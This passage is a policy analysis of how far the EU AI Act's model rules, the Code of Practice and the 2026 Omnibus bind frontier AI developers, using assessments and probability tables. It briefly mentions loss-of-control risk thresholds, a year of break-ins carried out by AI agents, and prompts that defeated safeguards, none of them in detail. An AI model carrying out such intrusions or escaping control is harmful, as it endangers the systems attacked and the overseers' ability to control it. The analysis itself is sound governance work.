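| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | biological and chemical | yes | no | no |

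If Meta adds a threshold for loss of control, California's law will be enough to explain it. A threshold for manipulation would be more informative. Meta has no commitments under the Code, so the likely causes would be Article 55 itself, imitation of Google, or Meta's own concern about the risk.

### Independent assessments

Much of the Code describes what the industry already did. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a late draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures. A passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles, so this doesn't prove that companies were already complying. But the overlap makes a signatory's compliance with those measures weak evidence that the Code changed anything.

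*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than the Code, so a low score doesn't mean a breach. The scores are most useful as a baseline. If a repeat in 2027 showed that signatories had improved more than Meta on points specific to the Code, such as forecasts of when a model will reach the next risk tier, that would be fairly good evidence that the Code was responsible.

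The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives a rough comparison of that kind. Its expert panel grades companies on their safety practices as a whole, not only on their documents. Between the July and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a C- to a C, and DeepSeek from an F to a D, while Anthropic stayed at a C+ and Meta at a D. Two signatories improved slightly, but DeepSeek, which hasn't signed, improved more. The grades are very weak evidence about the EU's influence, because five months is a short time and the panel's indicators changed between editions.

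Following the Code may also leave serious risks in place. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's Framework could look like, drawing mainly on the Code. METR, which tests frontier models, said it didn't believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels. This criticism is about whether the standard is strict enough, and even a weak standard could bind a careless company.

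### The problem of self-declaration

A developer defines its own tiers, chooses and runs most of the tests, sets the safety margin, judges the result and writes the report. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, object that the most demanding duties therefore depend on what providers declare about themselves, so they want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

A truthful report can still mislead if it includes many tests for bias and false statements but leaves whole categories of systemic risk unexamined. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the risks in the Code and concluded that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code requires. Developers' private tests may not have the same gaps, but outsiders can't easily check them.

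The Code gives the AI Office some means of checking, including the random samples of test outputs. Suppose a software fault makes a model fail in 20% of its test runs, so that it looks less dangerous than it is. Five random samples would include at least one faulty run 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If the fault affects only 5% of runs, the chance falls to 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise that 23% chance to 92%. But the developer draws the samples, so this method is better at catching mistakes than fraud.

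Outside evaluators can send details of their access directly to the AI Office, and the company must keep records of its key decisions and supply them on request. According to the Code's objectives, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still evaluate the model itself if it has the staff.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, but she thinks access alone is not enough because officials would still be applying the companies' own definitions. She proposes a public taxonomy of safety decisions that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her taxonomy would help with comparing companies, but audits are better at finding out whether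 a reported test happened, so neither can replace the other.

### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy makes the documents more useful. A public list of prompts that defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being safer or more capable. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, and their staff may describe weaknesses more frankly to a regulator than to the public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information.

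These reasons don't justify withholding everything. A company could publish its thresholds, the names of its outside evaluators, how many days they had and the dates of any changes without helping an attacker. Outsiders need these details to answer the four questions. At least one company considers that much openness manageable, since OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

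### How much each finding should count

The table shows what outsiders might learn from these documents by 31 December 2027. All the probabilities are assumptions, and each row starts again from 46%, leaving out Google's new threshold. Several findings can occur together, so it would be wrong to multiply their ratios as if they were independent.

| Finding | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 46% |
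|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework adds EU-specific headings or offices but keeps the old thresholds | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 47% |
| Public reports in 2027 mostly repeat earlier system cards under a new title | 45% | 65% | 0.69 | 37% |
| A signatory without a manipulation threshold adopts one and tests a model against it before release | 35% | 15% | 2.33 | 67% |
| A company revises a report after comments from the AI Office, and changes a test, safeguard or release | 15% | 3% | 5 | 81% |
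| A signatory weakens its framework and the AI Office does not visibly object | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 36% |

OpenAI's 2026 framework fits the first row, so it should hardly change the estimate. It would move to the third row if OpenAI set a measurable tier for manipulation and reported results against it. That is the easiest informative step for outsiders to watch for.

A revision made after comments from the AI Office would be the best evidence, but no case was publicly known by early December 2026. The AI Office might obtain such revisions privately, and both sides would have reasons not to disclose them. The ratio of 5 applies only if the revision changes what the company does. If the revision only explains an existing test more fully, the ratio would be close to 1.

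It is hard to judge whether a revision weakens a framework, because a company may replace a commitment that never worked with a better one. This difficulty applies to OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, which it began after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no such clause about rivals, but OpenAI says it will keep using both documents.

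If the rewrite keeps the halt and adds the new monitoring, OpenAI will have strengthened its rules, most likely because of the break-in. If it removes the halt just as OpenAI's models reach the threshold, OpenAI would have to explain the change to the AI Office, at least if the change also affected its EU Framework, which has a changelog for this purpose. The AI Office could then ask why a risk that once justified stopping had become acceptable. If the AI Office didn't object, other signatories could reasonably conclude that they may move their own thresholds when a model approaches them.

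## What the 2026 Omnibus delayed, and further changes to the law

A developer has less need to loosen its own safety framework if the EU loosens the law. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Omnibus, which took effect six days before many of the Act's original rules were due to apply. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* said in its headline that Europe was delaying most of its AI regulation. That is fair for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, but wrong for the rules on the models that frontier developers build.

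### The new dates

The new dates come from the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as education, biometrics and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
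| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The 2027 deadline for older models also stayed the same. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

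The first high-risk rules now start 29 days before the end of 2027, so they will provide almost no evidence by then about whether the Act changes anyone's behaviour.

### The new bans

Since 2 December 2026 no company may sell in the EU an AI system whose purpose is to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if its provider has not taken reasonable precautions and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. This second part of the ban matters more to frontier developers, several of which sell image generators. The Omnibus lists precautions such as training a system to refuse such requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

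A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times (2026). That percentage is more than twice the limit for breaches of the model rules. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

If xAI tightened the image tool in its chatbot Grok this winter, either the ban or the Digital Services Act (DSA) investigation that began in January 2026 could plausibly be the cause. The Commission also used the DSA for its own first step, sending questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the bans began. If a developer added a safeguard because of the ban, that would show that the AI Act had affected one of its products, but not that the rules on systemic risk had affected its models.

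### What changed for general-purpose models

The Omnibus made one change to the duties and codes in the model chapter. It removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained that formal approval was unnecessary because a code never created a legal presumption of compliance. The change makes little difference to signatories, who can still rely on the Code of Practice, but it could make a revised Code slightly easier to bring into use.

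Other parts of the Omnibus affect frontier developers indirectly. A new Article 4a lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. It creates no new duty.

The delay to the high-risk rules also postpones one obligation of companies that supply models to others. Under Article 25, if a recruitment firm builds a high-risk hiring tool on OpenAI's model, the two companies must agree in writing what information and technical access OpenAI will provide. That obligation now starts in December 2027, and the Omnibus makes breaching it punishable by a fine. The extra four months for marking AI-generated content also helped frontier developers that already had image or text generators on the market. Both delays concern AI systems, and the duties to test a model, reduce its risks and report incidents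 stayed in place.

### Products built by the model's own developer

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many of the products that frontier developers build on their own models. The office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group built both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT meets both conditions, because OpenAI built it on its own models and the Commission designated it under the DSA in August. National authorities still supervise some systems built by the model's developer, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts.

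Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes both categories as additions made by the Omnibus, but the original Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus extended that role to corporate groups and large platforms, and set out the powers that go with it.

These powers are in some ways stronger than those over models. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies with an order. At the maximum rate, a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion would pay about $2.7 million a day, and after 219 days its total penalties would equal the 3% maximum for an ordinary fine. Article 101, which covers models, allows fines but no daily penalties.

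The AI Office could therefore put more pressure on OpenAI over ChatGPT than over the model behind it. Information from an inspection may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include the model rules, so documents from a ChatGPT case might help in a case about the model. OpenAI could object that the AI Office was getting around the limits on its powers over models. Inspections would miss much of the evidence if a company kept its engineers and records in California.

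For now the AI Office has few rules to enforce against these products, mainly the bans and the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content. It will have much more to enforce from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply. But national authorities can already ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and it must say within four months whether it will act. Such requests could take staff away from supervising models. The Omnibus says the AI Office must have adequate resources, but it leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

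Cases about products will be easier to follow than evaluations of models, because the AI Office must publish its decisions to accept commitments or find a breach, including the company's name and any penalty. A published decision against a frontier developer over its chatbot would be good evidence that the AI Office is willing to act against such companies, but weaker evidence that the model rules bind, since the developer might have to change only a label or a filter.

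### The draft procedure for product cases

A company may ignore a simple request for information about a product, but it must answer a request made by decision, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. If it still doesn't answer, the AI Office can impose the daily penalties.

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for the later stages of these cases. Comments closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

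The Commission would have five years to fine a company, and Rijo reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a breach ended in January 2027, the Commission would normally have until January 2032 to impose a fine. A qualifying step in December 2031 would extend the deadline to December 2036, and later steps could not extend it beyond January 2037. The rules for model cases also have a five-year period and a ten-year limit. A company not fined by the end of 2027 could therefore still be fined for that year's conduct well into the 2030s.

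Under the draft, the company could see the Commission's evidence only through outside advisers, which would make it harder for the company's engineers to answer technical claims. The Omnibus also excludes the AI Office's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities from the right of access.

The Future of Life Institute broadly supported the rules on access and time limits. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The first request matters more for frontier developers because stronger protection might encourage companies that depend on their models to report faults.

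### Did the EU yield to pressure?

The Omnibus might show that EU legislators give way when companies and foreign governments object strongly enough, in which case they could weaken the frontier rules next. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels to ease the rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

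The EU also weakened a duty that already applied. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. This is a small exception to the statement in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, that nothing already in force was rolled back. It shows that the EU could also amend the model rules, even though they already apply.

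Henna Virkkunen defended the delay when the Commission proposed it in November 2025, saying it was "not about backing down from the rules" and that companies needed standards and guidelines first. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich doubted the Commission's claim that the deal was friendly to innovation, but he told The Decoder's readers that the delay was inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 date. His view supports the Commission's explanation and is more persuasive than Virkkunen's because he had no proposal to defend.

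The same explanation covers the EU's rules for frontier models, which it did not delay. High-risk systems lacked technical standards, and many national authorities were not ready to supervise them, whereas frontier models already had a Code of Practice and a supervisor. If legislators had simply wanted to please American developers and the US government, delaying the model rules would have been an obvious choice.

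Negotiators also made the Commission's proposal stricter in places. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, they restored a duty to register certain systems in a public database and shortened the extra time for marking generated content. Parliament resisted a plan to shift most of the responsibility for AI literacy from companies to governments, according to Hannes Snellman. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes the result as stronger oversight by the AI Office, and the new inspection powers and daily penalties support that description.

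On this evidence, the delay looks more like a response to missing standards than a retreat from regulating powerful companies, though lobbying may also have contributed. The Omnibus hardly changes the probability that the rules bind frontier developers. It left the model rules unchanged, but developers would have had little reason to seek a delay if those rules burdened them very little.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says she thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". If other critics agree, they will probably ask for more amendments before December 2027. Those amendments could be limited to high-risk systems, but any new proposal would give opponents of the model rules a chance to add their own demands.

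Recent political pressure over frontier models has instead been for enforcement. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell support the open letter calling for full enforcement. After a year of break-ins by AI agents, a proposal to relax the duties on testing and security would be hard to defend.

### Legal changes to watch until the end of 2027

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have proposed reopening the model chapter or raising the computing threshold. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law. At that speed, a bill to change the model duties would have to appear by the end of April 2027 to take effect that year, and it might take longer if it lacked the urgent deadline that the Omnibus had. But a proposal could affect developers before it became law, because a company that expected the EU to postpone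 a duty might delay the work needed to meet it.

The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. To be sure of a new threshold by the end of 2027, the Commission would have to send them the act by the end of June that year.

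A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would match the American state laws. It would exempt a model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training this model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest models would probably remain covered, but outsiders could no longer use models between the two thresholds to compare EU law with American law. The article also points out that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one above it. That is a reason to pay more attention to capabilities, but not to raise the threshold.

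A revised Code of Practice could matter more than either change, because the Code specifies most of what signatories do. It could require something developers don't yet do, such as testing every model against a measurable limit for harmful manipulation. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted that requirement, it would be moderate evidence that the rules bind, and their running the tests would be stronger evidence. If the revision let companies keep an "exploratory" approach to manipulation like OpenAI's, the Code would be following industry practice.

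New liability rules, which the four MEPs called for in September, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. They would probably not apply before 2028. Developers might still improve their records and tests to prepare for lawsuits, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the AI Act caused those improvements.

The table gives assumed probabilities for each change by 31 December 2027, starting from the 46% belief reached after the AI Office's November questions.

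| Change | Probability if the rules bind | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after, from 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes to delay or narrow the model duties | 8% | 10% | 0.8 | 41% |
| The threshold rises to 10²⁶ operations | 10% | 10% | 1 | 46% |
| A revised Code adds a demanding new measure, and the main signatories accept it | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 56% |
| A revised Code loosens a measure to fit existing practice | 9% | 15% | 0.6 | 34% |
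| The Commission proposes new liability rules | 20% | 20% | 1 | 46% |

A proposal to delay or narrow the model duties lowers the estimate for 2027 only slightly, because it has two opposite explanations. The Commission may have lost interest in enforcing the duties, or developers may have found them burdensome enough to lobby against. The proposal should lower forecasts for 2028 and later much more, since duties that the EU removes can't bind anyone. If developers argued for the proposal by naming tests they had added or releases they had delayed because of the Act, the estimate for 2027 should rise, even though forecasts for later years would fall.

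A separate proposal to amend data-protection law could also change the evidence. It would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data in developing AI, and by May 2026 Parliament and the Council broadly agreed on this point, according to Hannes Snellman. Data-protection law has been the main regulatory cause of late AI releases in the EU. If the proposal becomes law and delays then become rarer, that would be little evidence about the AI Act. If a model still arrived late only in the EU, the AI Act would be a more likely cause than before, and privacy rules a less likely one.
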